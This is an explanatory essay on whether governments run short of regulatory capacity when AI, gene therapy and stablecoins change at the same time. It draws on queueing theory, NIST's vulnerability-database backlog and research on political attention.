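# Regulatory bandwidth when several technologies change at once

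## What regulatory bandwidth is and why simultaneous change might exhaust it

Regulatory bandwidth is the amount of new regulatory work that a government can handle in a given time with the attention, expertise and staff it has. Every government runs into this limit, because there are always more problems than people to deal with them. A transition is a period in which a technology changes an industry enough to raise new questions for law and oversight, and the limit matters more when several transitions overlap.

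The United States had such an overlap in the autumn of 2026. Around 21 October the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which charters and supervises national banks, issued a final rule on stablecoins, digital tokens that keep a fixed value against a currency such as the dollar. The rule sets standards for the tokens' reserves and redemption (*OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework*, 2026). On 27 October the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether to approve new medicines, published draft guidance on individualized gene editing. It offers a route to approval for therapies that help different subsets of patients with the same disease (Jensen, *FDA unveils guidance for ‘plug and play’ gene therapies*, 2026). Congress still had to decide what, if anything, to require of companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose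 systems of the day. It had taken up hundreds of AI bills in a single session, many of which never passed their own chamber (Dickinson and Frazier, *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, 2025).

Can one government do all of this well at the same time? The answer depends on three things that the word bandwidth lumps together.

Attention is the time decision-makers give to an issue. The president's time and the Senate's floor time are both limited. After the stablecoin statute (the GENIUS Act) passed in July 2025, lawmakers turned to a larger bill on crypto markets, the Clarity Act, according to The Block's *OCC races to finalize GENIUS Act stablecoin rules by November* (2026). One issue crowds out another when it takes up the same people or time, so that the other gets less attention or slower treatment.

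Expertise is knowing enough about a technology to judge it. Scholars of organisations call the ability to find, understand and use new outside knowledge absorptive capacity, and an agency full of good lawyers can have very little of it. Sometimes only a few people at an agency have it. In June 2026 the head of the FDA's gene and cell therapy review office left, and the acting director of the centre that oversees the office took over that job as well, as Gardner (2026) reported in *Top FDA gene and cell therapy regulator to step down*. The gene-editing guidance came out four months later.

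Throughput is the number of laws, rules, reviews or cases that a government finishes per year. Backlog is work that has arrived but is not finished. Utilisation is the rate at which work arrives at a stage divided by the rate at which that stage can finish it. Much of this work is not rule-writing. Between January 2025 and August 2026, the OCC received 40 applications for new bank charters, 23 of them from applicants that planned to deal in digital assets, according to Orrick's *Comptroller Gould highlights digital asset efforts* (2026). Staff have to review those applications while colleagues write the stablecoin rule.

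High throughput alone is a poor sign that a regulator is working well. Dickinson and Frazier point out that when a legislature requires audits and technical assessments without paying for anyone able to evaluate them, it gets paperwork and the appearance of oversight.

### From a new problem to an enforced rule

A problem goes through several stages before an official enforces a rule about it, and different people run each stage.

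| Stage | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Notice: officials learn of the problem | Agency staff, congressional committees, state officials | European Commission, EU agencies, national authorities |
| Agenda: leaders take it up | President, congressional leaders, agency heads | Commission, which alone can propose most laws |
| Statute | House and Senate pass a bill, president signs | Parliament and Council (the national ministers) agree on a text |
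| Agency rule | Agency proposes, hears comments, finalises; a White House office reviews major rules | Commission adopts detailed acts, often from drafts by EU agencies |
| Court challenge | Federal courts | Court of Justice of the EU, national courts |
| Supervision | Federal and state agencies | Mostly national authorities; the Commission for general-purpose AI models |
| Revision | Congress or the agency, by the same route again | Commission proposes, Parliament and Council agree again |

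The stablecoin law has gone through most of these, so it is a good example. President Trump signed the GENIUS Act in July 2025. The statute left most of the detail for agencies to settle in binding rules. In this process, called rulemaking, an agency usually publishes a proposal, takes public comments and then issues a final text. OCC (2026) announced its proposal on 25 February 2026. The proposal was 376 pages long, according to PYMNTS's *OCC Races the Clock to Finish GENIUS Act Stablecoin Rules*, and the public had until 1 May to comment. Congress had given the agencies one year, but they missed that deadline, and the OCC issued its final rule about fifteen months after Trump signed the law.

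The delay left issuers somewhat less time to study the final rules. Cooley's *OCC Proposes Rule Establishing Regulatory Framework for Issuing Stablecoins* explains that the law takes effect on 18 January 2027 or 120 days after the final rules, whichever comes first. Issuers would have had the full 120 days if the agencies had met the July deadline, but they got about 90.

Two offices of the Treasury Department also issued a separate proposal on money laundering and sanctions, and the OCC then proposed to amend its own draft with a single paragraph that refers to theirs. The OCC's final rule leaves that subject to another rulemaking. One statute in one field thus created work for several agencies, and part of that work was keeping their texts consistent.

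After a final rule, companies or advocacy groups can sue, typically arguing that the agency went beyond the statute or ignored evidence, so agencies write longer justifications in advance. Some scholars hold that such added procedures and court review have made rulemaking slow and rare, a claim known as ossification. Officials then supervise the industry for as long as it exists, through licensing, inspections and penalties. Revision tends to come last in both time and priority, since agencies have traditionally aimed to write rules that nobody will need to change.

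A government can sometimes skip stages. The FDA needed no new statute for gene-editing treatments because existing law gives it power over them. It also chose to issue guidance, which explains how the agency intends to apply the law and binds companies less than a rule would. Such shortcuts make it hard to judge a government's capacity by counting its statutes.

Only some stages are shared, meaning that work from several fields must pass through them. OCC lawyers don't review gene therapies, and FDA reviewers don't write reserve requirements, so the two October documents probably competed little for agency staff. But a stablecoin bill and an AI bill compete for time on the Senate floor, and major rules from different departments go to the same White House reviewers. If simultaneous change exhausts regulatory bandwidth, it most likely does so at these shared stages.

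### Two older arguments about law and technology

People worried that law was too slow long before the present overlap of changing technologies. The best-known version of this worry is the pacing problem, the claim that technology changes faster than the law that governs it. Gary Marchant, an American law professor, and others set it out in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), a book that covers biotechnology, nanotechnology, computer privacy and autonomous robots. They argue that technical change has sped up while the institutions that oversee it have, if anything, slowed down, with legislatures in gridlock, agencies weighed down by procedure and courts taking years. As a result, some technologies fall under outdated rules and others under no real oversight.

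Part of the lag is deliberate, though. Regulators wait because many inventions fail and because a technology's risks become clearer as people use it, as Margan explains in *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1*, an article for American actuaries. Margan reserves the term "pacing problem" for a lag that has become unreasonable, which is sensible but requires someone to decide how much lag is reasonable.

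The Collingridge dilemma, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980, explains why waiting is itself dangerous. Early in a technology's life, nobody can say what to control because its effects are unknown. Later the effects are plain, but the technology is hard to change because businesses, habits and political interests have grown up around it. In a sentence reprinted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012), Collingridge wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". He added that once the need is obvious, change has become "expensive, difficult and time consuming".

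The dilemma is real, but governments can sometimes avoid it. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews several decades of experience and finds whole classes of technology that governments have managed well. When a new machine does harm through a familiar mechanism, such as exhaust fumes, regulators can work out what to control. They still often act late, as they did with cars, when millions of dirty ones were on the road before anyone began to clean them up. Civil aviation and nuclear power are harder to analyse, but a few competent organisations run them and can build in layers of precaution. The hard cases include harms that work by newly discovered mechanisms, and diffuse technologies whose capabilities nobody can define well. Frontier AI closely fits the latter description. Gene therapies are easier in one respect, because a company must win approval before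 selling them, so the regulator still has control when it learns the most.

Collingridge recommended favoring technologies and policies that are easy to correct when they turn out badly. This is good advice, but the corrections add work to the revision stage, which governments already tend to leave until last.

Neither argument is about several technologies at once. The pacing problem compares the speed of technology with the speed of law, and the gap would exist even if there were only one new technology. Collingridge described the life of a single technology, and even a government with unlimited staff would face his dilemma, because officials cannot observe effects that have not happened yet. Extending either argument to simultaneous change requires the added premise that work on one technology slows or worsens work on another.

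Margan comes close to explaining why simultaneous change might exhaust regulatory bandwidth, arguing that technologies in many fields, from genomics to digital wallets, are developing together and that regulators who rush to the most urgent ones delay the others. Some products also combine several technologies and fall under several regulators, who must first decide which of them is responsible. Both mechanisms are plausible, and the three stablecoin offices are a small example of the second. It is still unclear how large the effect is.

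### A century of change in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, first published in March 2025, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research group Forethought make the much bolder argument that AI able to speed up research could compress a century of technical progress into a decade or less.

Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. The paper estimates that AI research effort grows about 25-fold a year, because each year developers have roughly 2.5 times as much computing power to run models, and models need about a tenth as much to run. This hardly affects the total while AI's share is small, but once AI does as much research as people do, total research effort starts to grow at something like the AI rate. Discoveries also get harder as the easy ones are made, and researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. Allowing for both,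 the paper calculates that a century of progress in ten years needs total research effort to rise about 600-fold over the decade. In its conservative scenario, effort rises ten-million-fold. Slow experiments and scarce equipment increase the effort needed, but the paper still considers a century of progress in a decade more likely than not.

Such a decade would raise many consequential, hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession, on new weapons, the legal standing of digital minds, and who may claim resources in space. The people deciding would think no faster than they do now, and elections, legislative sessions and terms of office would keep to their calendars. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates this with a thought experiment in which the technical change of 1925 to 2025 happens at its actual pace, but every human being is awake for only one hour and forty minutes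 a day. That is a tenth of an ordinary waking day, so the effect is the same as speeding up technology tenfold while people stay the same. If everything had happened ten times faster, including people's actions, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to choose his response. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within twenty-four hours would have been different and far riskier.

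The same arithmetic applies to more routine work, such as the stablecoin rule. Fifteen months from statute to final rule is tolerable at today's pace. If the world moved ten times faster, the industry would go through twelve and a half years' worth of present-day change before the agency finished.

The forecast depends on AI matching human researchers and on growth continuing afterwards, and both could fail. Even if both hold, regulatory work wouldn't necessarily rise tenfold, because many discoveries need no rule. The forecast is for the fastest progress in fields that run on reasoning and simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and slower progress where experiments take time, as in drug development. The load might therefore grow very unevenly, with the FDA under less strain than whoever oversees AI.

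Another objection is that AI would help regulators too. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this in part, but they argue that some decisions will arrive before AI is good enough to help with them, that new institutions and treaties can take years to negotiate however good the advice, and that officials may be slow to use or trust AI advice. This seems right, but it concerns only a few momentous decisions. A government could be ready for those and still be overwhelmed by ordinary rulemaking, or it could keep up with ordinary rulemaking and be unprepared for the momentous decisions.

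### What it means for bandwidth to bind

Some people doubt that limited capacity is the problem. Dickinson and Frazier think existing law is mostly enough, since courts already know how to handle defamation, negligence and defective products whether or not AI is involved. They also think slowness is useful, because a hasty statute locks in mistakes that outlast the technology. Others think governments have the capacity to act but lack the political will. *Social Control of Technological Risks* allows for this by treating the ability to build political support as a separate component of control, alongside administrative capacity, technical competence and legal authority.

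Choosing between these views requires the idea of a binding constraint, the limit whose easing would improve the result most, while easing the others would do little. For example, a bakery might have mixers that can make dough for 100 loaves an hour, an oven that can bake 40, and customers who would buy 90. It sells 40 loaves an hour because the oven is the binding constraint. A second oven would raise sales to 80, while a second mixer or a bigger shop window would change nothing. A third oven would raise sales only to 90, because customer demand would then be the binding constraint.

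Bandwidth may or may not be the bottleneck in a government's response to new technologies. We can test this by looking at cases where capacity changed and little else did. The bottleneck can also differ from one stage of regulation to the next. If an AI bill is stuck because the two parties disagree about what it should do, hiring fifty more lawyers at the OCC won't help it pass.

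## Counting the work that arrives and finding where it queues

To find out whether a government is short of bandwidth, it helps to start with the work that reaches it, which falls into three kinds. One-off rules are statutes, regulations and guidance, such as the stablecoin rule. Recurring reviews are the drug trials, model tests and licence applications that officials check for as long as an industry exists. Incidents and enforcement cover breaches, frauds and newly found dangers, which arrive unscheduled.

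| | One-off rules | Recurring reviews | Incidents and enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Whether and how to bind developers of frontier models | Tests of new models | Software flaws, many of them found with AI: about 100,000 by mid-November 2026, against 48,150 in all of 2025 |
| Biotechnology | Draft guidance on individualized gene editing, October 2026 | Trial applications and product approvals | Reports of harm to patients, recalls |
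| Finance | Stablecoin rules | 40 applications for national bank charters, January 2025 to August 2026 | Cyberattacks, fraud, weak encryption |

Adding these numbers up would be a mistake, because a bank charter takes far more work than a software flaw. Converting the counts into staff time makes them comparable. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a charter application takes 500 hours and a flaw takes half an hour. Then 40 applications and 40,000 flaws each take 20,000 hours, or about a year's work for a dozen people.

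If the three transitions were giving American agencies many more rules to write, the national totals might show it, but so far they don't. *Recent Rulemakings Reviewed* (Leahey, 2026) reports that the Federal Register, the US government's daily journal, published 234 final rules and 139 proposed ones in October 2026, compared with 275 and 126 in October 2024. Documents marked "significant" fell from 41 to 22. October 2025 isn't a useful comparison because a 43-day government shutdown began that month. Leahey also reports 216 final rules in September 2026, down from 239 a year earlier. These totals count finished documents in every field, so a low total could mean that agencies have little to do, that they are working slowly, or that the government doesn't want to write rules.

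Rules also create review work, as the stablecoin rule now does for the OCC. A transition can therefore leave a government with a permanently higher workload after the last rule is final, even if the monthly count of new rules is low.

### How work spreads from one field to another

AI creates work for regulators in other fields by speeding those fields up. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design new proteins, work that specialised biology models usually do. In laboratory tests, proteins based on the designs showed signs of binding to five targets. A company would still have to turn such a protein into a drug candidate and test it in animals before asking the FDA for permission to test it in people. If AI fills the FDA's queue, it will do so years later, and the agency will see the applications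 coming.

The cryptographic discoveries of December 2026 came without such warning. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had already told the US government. They haven't named the algorithms and see no immediate threat to the public. The remedy is to move to post-quantum cryptography, which consists of encryption and signature methods based on different mathematics and designed to withstand future quantum computers.

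One discovery of this kind affects nearly every supervisor, because nearly all of them oversee organisations that use encryption. The National Security Agency (NSA) acted first, on 2 December, by urging operators of national security systems to speed up their switch. The same day, it said in a joint statement with two other federal offices that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

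On 2 December the Bank of England told the heads of major banks that they must switch to quantum protection faster, according to Sexton (2026), in *Regulators tell lenders to speed up quantum protection for borrower data*. It did so at the first meeting of a council it had set up to deal with AI-powered cyber threats. On 3 December Switzerland's regulator, FINMA, told institutions to plan early, citing its own survey, which had found missing action plans. The same day, Martin Moloney of the Financial Stability Board, which sets standards for financial regulators worldwide, said that it was "not obvious or clear how we get to where we need to", as The Jerusalem Post reported in *Global finance watchdogs struggle to mitigate growing cyber risks, official warn*. He added that governments treat cyber threats as matters of national security and may disagree about what to do, which makes the threats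 hard for an international body to handle.

British supervisors were already dealing with a different discovery. Anthropic had recently published four papers on mathematical advances made with AI, one of which concerned a problem underlying the new post-quantum standards. Katharine Braddick, who runs Britain's bank supervisor, told a parliamentary committee on 1 December that regulators were concerned about such research, and the supervisor urged banks to prepare contingency plans, according to Business Quarter's *Regulators urge banks to prepare for encryption risks* (2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged that the result posed no practical threat to the standards. So within two days banks were told to adopt post-quantum cryptography faster and to plan for weaknesses in cryptography, possibly including the post-quantum kind.

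The United States has no deadline by which private lenders must switch. An executive order from June 2026 gives federal agencies until the end of 2030 for one part of the change and the end of 2031 for another. It also calls for a proposed rule, due on 19 December, that would bind some government contractors. Sexton points out that mortgage lenders under the Federal Trade Commission already have to use encryption that meets "current cryptographic standards". That duty changes when the standards do, without a new rule. In September, before any of this, Meghji (2026) argued in *Is the U.S. Banking System Ready for a Post-Quantum Future?* that the hardest deadline for American banks came from foreign supervisors and from SWIFT, the network banks use to send payment messages. He also thought that three of his four proposed fixes needed no new authority from Congress.

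The immediate load therefore fell on supervisors and security specialists, and hardly at all on legislatures.

### Does invention create the work, or adoption?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give a good reason to expect work to reach regulators more slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and people and firms adopting those products. They argue that adoption moves only as fast as organisations can change. Factory owners could buy electric motors for decades before they got much out of them, because they first had to redesign their factories. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the slowest adoption in fields where mistakes are dangerous, partly because regulators there already demand proof of safety. They also warn against reading too much into usage figures. About 40 percent of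 American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but this amounted to between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of working hours.

If they are right, regulators have more time than the speed of AI research suggests. If a hospital takes ten years to adopt a tool, questions about it will reach the agency at a manageable pace over those ten years, and the agency can hire as it goes.

The events of 2026 support this for some kinds of work. Recurring reviews depend on firms deciding to build something and apply, as the protein designs show. Organisations are also still slow. Britain's timetable for post-quantum cryptography lets firms take until 2035, and FINMA found Swiss institutions without a plan. (They can move faster when they want to: Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their own switch forward from several years out to the first half of 2027.)

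Incidents can create work for regulators before the public adopts a technology. The cryptographic weaknesses came from unreleased models, yet they occupied supervisors in several countries within days. A few capable users can find a weakness, but removing it means changing systems everywhere. Slow adoption of the fix then adds to the regulator's work, because somebody has to chase the firms that haven't switched. I therefore think the normal-technology argument is mostly right about licences and approvals but mostly wrong about incidents.

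### A queue that AI helped to fill

The best public record of a government office facing AI-driven work comes from the National Vulnerability Database, run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Researchers and software companies report flaws to a common catalogue, which gives each flaw an identifier (a CVE number). The database copies each entry within about an hour. In a step NIST calls enrichment, analysts then add details such as the flaw's severity and the product versions it affects, which security teams need to decide what to fix first. NIST isn't regulating anybody here, but the work resembles a licensing queue because outsiders wait while trained people process incoming files.

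According to Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 security flaws in 2026 by 13 November. Another count, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 a day later, more than double the 48,150 for the whole of 2025. A researcher at VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to people searching code with AI. The flaws come from many different finders, and VulnCheck credits Anthropic's own bug-finding programme with only 442 of them, about half a percent.

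But the queue began before the surge. In *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026), the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, traced it to February 2024, when NIST let the contract for its analysts lapse. A larger company had bought the contractor in 2021, which disqualified it from a contract reserved for small businesses. NIST managers knew this by July 2022 but had no new contract until May 2024, and the new analysts were not fully trained until November. Meanwhile, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which had paid about half of the database's costs, stopped paying. The division chief in charge was unwilling to ask for more money, citing other priorities in the same laboratory, a small, clear case of crowding out.

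NIST promised to clear the backlog by the end of September 2024, which required processing about 6,200 flaws a month. The inspectors estimated that the analysts could have managed about 5,300 if all of them had been trained and had done nothing else. The analysts have never processed more than 5,000 in a month. The backlog grew from about 13,000 in June 2024 to over 27,000 at the end of 2025. During that time CISA ran a similar programme with the same contractor, and the two agencies duplicated work at least 21,000 times. For months NIST didn't use CISA's results because its software couldn't show which agency they came from.

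Bad management explains much of this, but the number of flaws that arrived in 2026 makes it harder to believe that it explains everything. The inspectors projected in May that the year's total would pass 60,000 flaws. It passed 100,000 by mid-November, or about 9,600 a month. That is nearly twice the most that NIST has ever processed in a month, and far above the 5,300 that the inspectors thought possible with perfect use of the staff. Fixing every fault the inspectors found would have shortened the queue, but it would still have grown unless new tools also made each analyst much faster.

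NIST enriched nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, 45 percent more than in any earlier year, but has since stopped trying to process them all (NIST, 2026). On the day it announced this, NIST computer scientist Harold Booth told a conference, "Our ability to keep up is just not there" (Infosecurity Magazine, *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*, 2026). Since 15 April, NIST has put flaws that attackers are known to exploit and flaws in critical software first, and listed the rest as lowest priority (SecurityWeek, *NIST Prioritizes NVD Enrichment for CVEs in CISA KEV, Critical Software*). It also moved its entire backlog of unprocessed flaws from before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled".

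How bad that is depends on how many of the neglected flaws matter. Cisco researchers found that published flaws rose 105 percent in a year, while additions to CISA's list of flaws that attackers have used rose only 37 percent (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). Microsoft's October update covered 1,415 flaws, of which attackers had exploited one. A later count in KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) shows 324 additions to CISA's list by 27 November, compared with 224 in all of 2025. VulnCheck's figures are less comforting because they put the exploited share at a steady 1.4 percent or so. If that share holds while the total doubles, the number of exploited flaws doubles too.

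The urgent part of the load is far smaller than the headline number, and putting it first is sensible, but NIST hasn't always managed to. It took longer than one working day on 34 percent of the 226 flaws the inspectors examined, all of which joined the exploited list between February 2024 and December 2025. The inspectors also surveyed security professionals who had complained to Congress about the database, and three quarters of those who answered said they now relied on it less. Some of the work has moved from the government to other organisations, many of which will have to do the analysis themselves or buy it.

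The surge may also pass. Cisco's researchers expect it to level off once AI has worked through the old code.

### Why waits grow so fast near full capacity

At NIST, more work arrives than the office can do, so the backlog keeps growing until someone drops files. Most offices have enough capacity on average but can still have very long waits, and a short formula from queueing theory shows why.

Take an office that handles files one at a time, in order. It can finish *c* files a year, and *a* files arrive a year, with *a* smaller than *c*. Files arrive at random moments, and some take much longer than others. The average time from a file's arrival to its completion is then

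W = 1 / (c − a)

The formula follows from two facts. First, when a new file arrives, an average of N files are already in the office. The office must process those and then the new one, and each takes 1/c of a year on average, so W = (N + 1)/c. Second, by Little's law, the average number of files in an office equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time each one stays, so N = a × W. Substituting this into the first equation and solving for W gives the formula.

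Here is what it gives for an office that can finish ten files a year.

| Arrivals per year | Utilisation | Average time in the office | Average number of files there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60% | 3 months | 1.5 |
| 8 | 80% | 6 months | 4 |
| 9 | 90% | 12 months | 9 |
| 9.6 | 96% | 30 months | 24 |

Between the top row and the bottom one, the load rises by 60 percent and the wait rises tenfold. An office with spare time uses quiet weeks to catch up after busy ones. At 96 percent there are almost no quiet weeks, so the backlog from every bad month lasts a long time.

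Little's law holds far more widely than the formula and is useful for rough checks. At the end of 2025, NIST had about 27,000 unprocessed flaws and was finishing about 3,500 a month. If it had worked through them in order, a flaw arriving then would have waited nearly eight months.

The formula needs more care because governments break most of its assumptions. Arrivals aren't random and independent, since statutory deadlines make several rules fall due together and a single discovery can create work for several supervisors in one week. This bunching makes waits longer than the formula predicts. Most offices also have many reviewers rather than one, which shortens waits when the load is light but helps much less near full capacity. Waits are also shorter when files are routine and take about the same time. If every file took equally long, the time spent waiting for a turn would halve.

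Capacity also varies. The Federal Register published only 99 final rules in October 2025, when the shutdown began, and NIST's enrichment nearly stopped when the contract lapsed. Capacity can also increase, as it did when NIST processed 45 percent more.

The 30-month wait in the table is a long-run average. An office whose arrivals rose from 6 to 9.6 a year would take decades to reach it, and its waits would grow much less in the first few years. So the formula is better for identifying which offices are at risk of long waits than for predicting next year's delay.

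The most important assumption is that nobody drops any files, but governments drop them all the time. NIST did it openly with its "Not Scheduled" label. In Congress, every bill that hasn't passed dies at the end of a two-year term, so an overloaded legislature never builds up a 30-month queue, and more bills die instead. Measuring only how long successful bills took would make an overloaded legislature look like it was coping quite well.

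### Where simultaneous change does its damage

The discussion so far has covered one office with one stream of work. When several fields are involved, it matters a great deal whether the same office handles them.

Suppose that AI, biotechnology and finance each produce six files a year. Each field has its own agency, which can finish ten a year, so a file spends three months there on average. Every file must then pass through one shared stage that can finish 20 a year. Eighteen arrive, so a file spends six months there on average. If the load in all three fields rises by 10 percent, the average time at the separate agencies goes from 3 months to about 3.5. At the shared stage, arrivals rise from 18 to 19.8 a year, and the long-run average time goes from six months to five years.

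Growth in one field also starts to delay the others. If the total is again 18 files and finance alone grows, from 6 files to 7.5, the finance agency is barely affected. But the average time at the shared stage rises from six months to two years, including for AI and biotechnology files, though neither of those fields has changed. Finance crowds out the other fields without anyone deciding to favour it.

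If the three fields pooled their agencies into one that could finish 30 files a year, the average time per file would fall from three months to one, because staff who were idle in one field could help with a rush in another. The problem with the shared stages of government, such as the Senate floor, is that their capacity doesn't grow with the number of fields that use them, even if a country creates a new agency for each new technology.

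| Stage | Shared between fields? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Floor of the legislature | Yes | One chamber with one calendar |
| Head of government | Yes | One person and a small staff |
| Central review of rules | Yes | The same reviewers read major rules from all departments |
| People who can judge advanced AI | Yes, though they work in many agencies | Every agency recruits from the same small group |
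| Courts | Partly | Lawsuits from all fields, but many judges working in parallel |
| Bank examiners | Mostly not | Their own field, plus whatever AI does to banks |
| Drug reviewers | Mostly not | Their own field |

Some of these rows are debatable. I call courts partly shared because a lawsuit over a drug and one over a bank charter usually go to different judges, so one slow case doesn't have to hold up the other. The Supreme Court is an exception because its nine justices hear every case together.

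Bank examiners and drug reviewers work in separate agencies, so new drugs add nothing to bank examiners' workload, but AI adds some. At a congressional hearing in June 2026, senior officials from the four main federal regulators of banks and credit unions discussed both stablecoins and AI-driven cyber threats, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Push Stablecoin Rules While Warning on AI Risks* (2026). They also said they were redirecting examinations towards material financial risk and away from procedural failings, which might free some time. An AI transition adds work to every agency whose industry uses AI, so it weakens the protection that separate agencies normally give.

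Of the stages that supervisors share, specialist advice is the easiest to overlook. When the cryptographic research appeared, British bank supervisors could not work out for themselves whether the mathematics endangered payments, so the judgment came from the NCSC, whose view the prime minister's office also cited. The NCSC's experts advise on hospitals, power grids and government networks as well as banks. If three discoveries like this arrived in one month, each supervisor might have plenty of staff to write to its own firms, but all of them would be waiting for the same few cryptographers to tell them what to write.

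## Measuring political attention and the output of legislatures

Political leaders are an even scarcer shared resource than cryptographers, and political scientists have spent decades measuring how leaders divide their attention. The best-known work is by the Americans Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner, who developed punctuated equilibrium theory to explain why most policies barely change for years and then change a great deal at once.

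The psychologist and economist Herbert Simon observed that a person can consciously attend to only one thing at a time. Organisations can attend to more because they can divide their work. In *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (2006), Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues describe how governments divide theirs. Thousands of issues go to small communities of specialists, such as a congressional committee, the agency it oversees and the interest groups that deal with both. These communities work in parallel, bargaining with little news coverage and mostly making small adjustments. The president and Congress as a whole can't work in parallel like this, so they take up only one or a few prominent issues at a time.

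An issue moves from the specialists to the leaders when outsiders become interested, often because people have begun to see it differently. People once associated civilian nuclear power with economic progress and technical skill, and a small group of experts controlled the policy. The experts lost control when opponents got people to associate nuclear power with danger and environmental damage. Such newcomers tend to want change, and attention attracts more attention, so a modest event can then lead to a large change in the law. Later the leaders move on and the specialists regain control of the issue, under new arrangements that may last a long time.

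American crime policy went through the whole cycle. The federal government did relatively little about crime until the late 1960s. Then, as riots broke out in many cities, press coverage of crime, congressional hearings on it and the share of Americans who called it the country's most important problem rose together. Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Afterwards the three measures stopped moving together, and specialists again handled crime policy.

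The leaders in this theory are a shared stage like the ones in the queueing examples, except that they pick the most prominent issue instead of taking files in order. A less prominent issue can wait indefinitely while the law on it drifts further from the facts, so the law needs a large correction when leaders finally take up the issue. Giving leaders more information wouldn't shorten the wait. Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *The Politics of Attention*, point out that agencies, lobbyists and academics already send lawmakers more than they can sort.

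### The shape of policy change

To test the theory, Jones and Baumgartner used the Policy Agendas Project, a database that sorts hearings, bills, laws, budgets and opinion polls into the same set of topics. They compared it with an older view, incrementalism, which holds that governments take last year's policy and adjust it a little. Jones and Baumgartner, in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, write incrementalism as an equation:

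P(t) = P(t − 1) + e(t)

Here P(t) is this year's policy, say the budget of a programme, and e(t) is the adjustment, which is the sum of many influences. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent influences tends towards a normal distribution, or bell curve. This holds even if the individual influences are as irregular as wars and floods, provided that no few of them dominate. So if governments respond in proportion to what happens in the world, annual changes should form a bell curve.

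They don't. Jones and Baumgartner pooled the annual percentage changes, after inflation, in 60 categories of US federal spending from 1947 to 2003. Compared with a bell curve, there were far too many tiny changes, too few moderate ones and too many huge ones. Statisticians call such a distribution leptokurtic, and one common measure of it is kurtosis:

K = average of (x − m)⁴ / [average of (x − m)²]²

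where x is a change and m is the average change. A bell curve always has a kurtosis of 3. Now imagine a programme whose budget stays the same in 24 years out of 25 and jumps by 50 percent, up or down with equal probability, in the other. Its standard deviation is 10 percentage points, which sounds like ordinary fluctuation, but its kurtosis is 25. An official who looked only at the standard deviation would have no idea how this programme behaves.

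The pattern gets stronger as an issue moves through the legislative process. Newspaper coverage, bill introductions and congressional hearings come closer to a bell curve than laws and budgets do. This makes sense because a committee chair can call a hearing fairly easily, while a law needs majorities in two chambers, usually 60 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature. Baumgartner and his colleagues call this resistance "friction" and argue that it holds back change until enough pressure builds to overcome it.

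Friction has two sources, and only one is a shortage of bandwidth. Leaders need attention to notice a problem and work out what to do. The rules also let a minority block the result, however much time leaders have. The budget figures can't separate the two.

Some other evidence suggests that attention matters in its own right. Researchers have found the same pattern of budget changes in Britain, Denmark, Germany, France and Belgium, some of which have far more centralised governments than the United States. There is also a rare hint that added capacity makes policy smoother. Baumgartner and colleagues cite a finding that school systems with more bureaucracy adjusted their spending to their finances better than those with less, presumably because they had more people gathering and processing information.

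A serious limitation of the theory, which its proponents acknowledge, is that it cannot predict which issue will reach the top of the agenda next, or when. Bursts of activity also do not prove that one issue took attention away from another. To show that, researchers need an event that absorbs attention but is unrelated to the merits of the decision it displaces.

### Relief for disasters during the Olympics

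Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, used the Olympic Games as an event that displaces other news. They open with two storms in India. One reportedly killed 250 people, American television covered it, and two days later the US ambassador declared a disaster, which released relief money. About a year later, in May 1999, a storm of similar size killed 278 people on the same day as a school shooting near Atlanta. The networks covered the shooting but not the storm, and the storm's victims got no relief from the US government.

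Eisensee and Strömberg collected data on 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. American officials sent relief to about 19 percent of them, and network news covered about 10 percent. Worse disasters get both more coverage and more relief, so simply comparing the covered disasters with the rest would be misleading. Instead, they measured how busy the news was for unrelated reasons, using the dates of 18 Olympic Games and the number of minutes that news programmes gave to their top three stories.

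A disaster during the Olympics was about 5 percentage points less likely to make the news and 6 points less likely to receive relief. Disasters usually received relief 19 percent of the time, so the 6-point drop reduced the chance by nearly a third. When the top three news stories took up 2.4 more minutes than usual, the chance of relief fell by about 3 points.

News coverage matters most for borderline disasters, because the worst are certain to receive relief and the smallest are never considered for it. Eisensee and Strömberg estimate that coverage raises the chance of relief by around 70 percentage points, with a wide margin of error, for disasters that make the news only when little else is happening. The average effect across all disasters is probably no more than 16 points.

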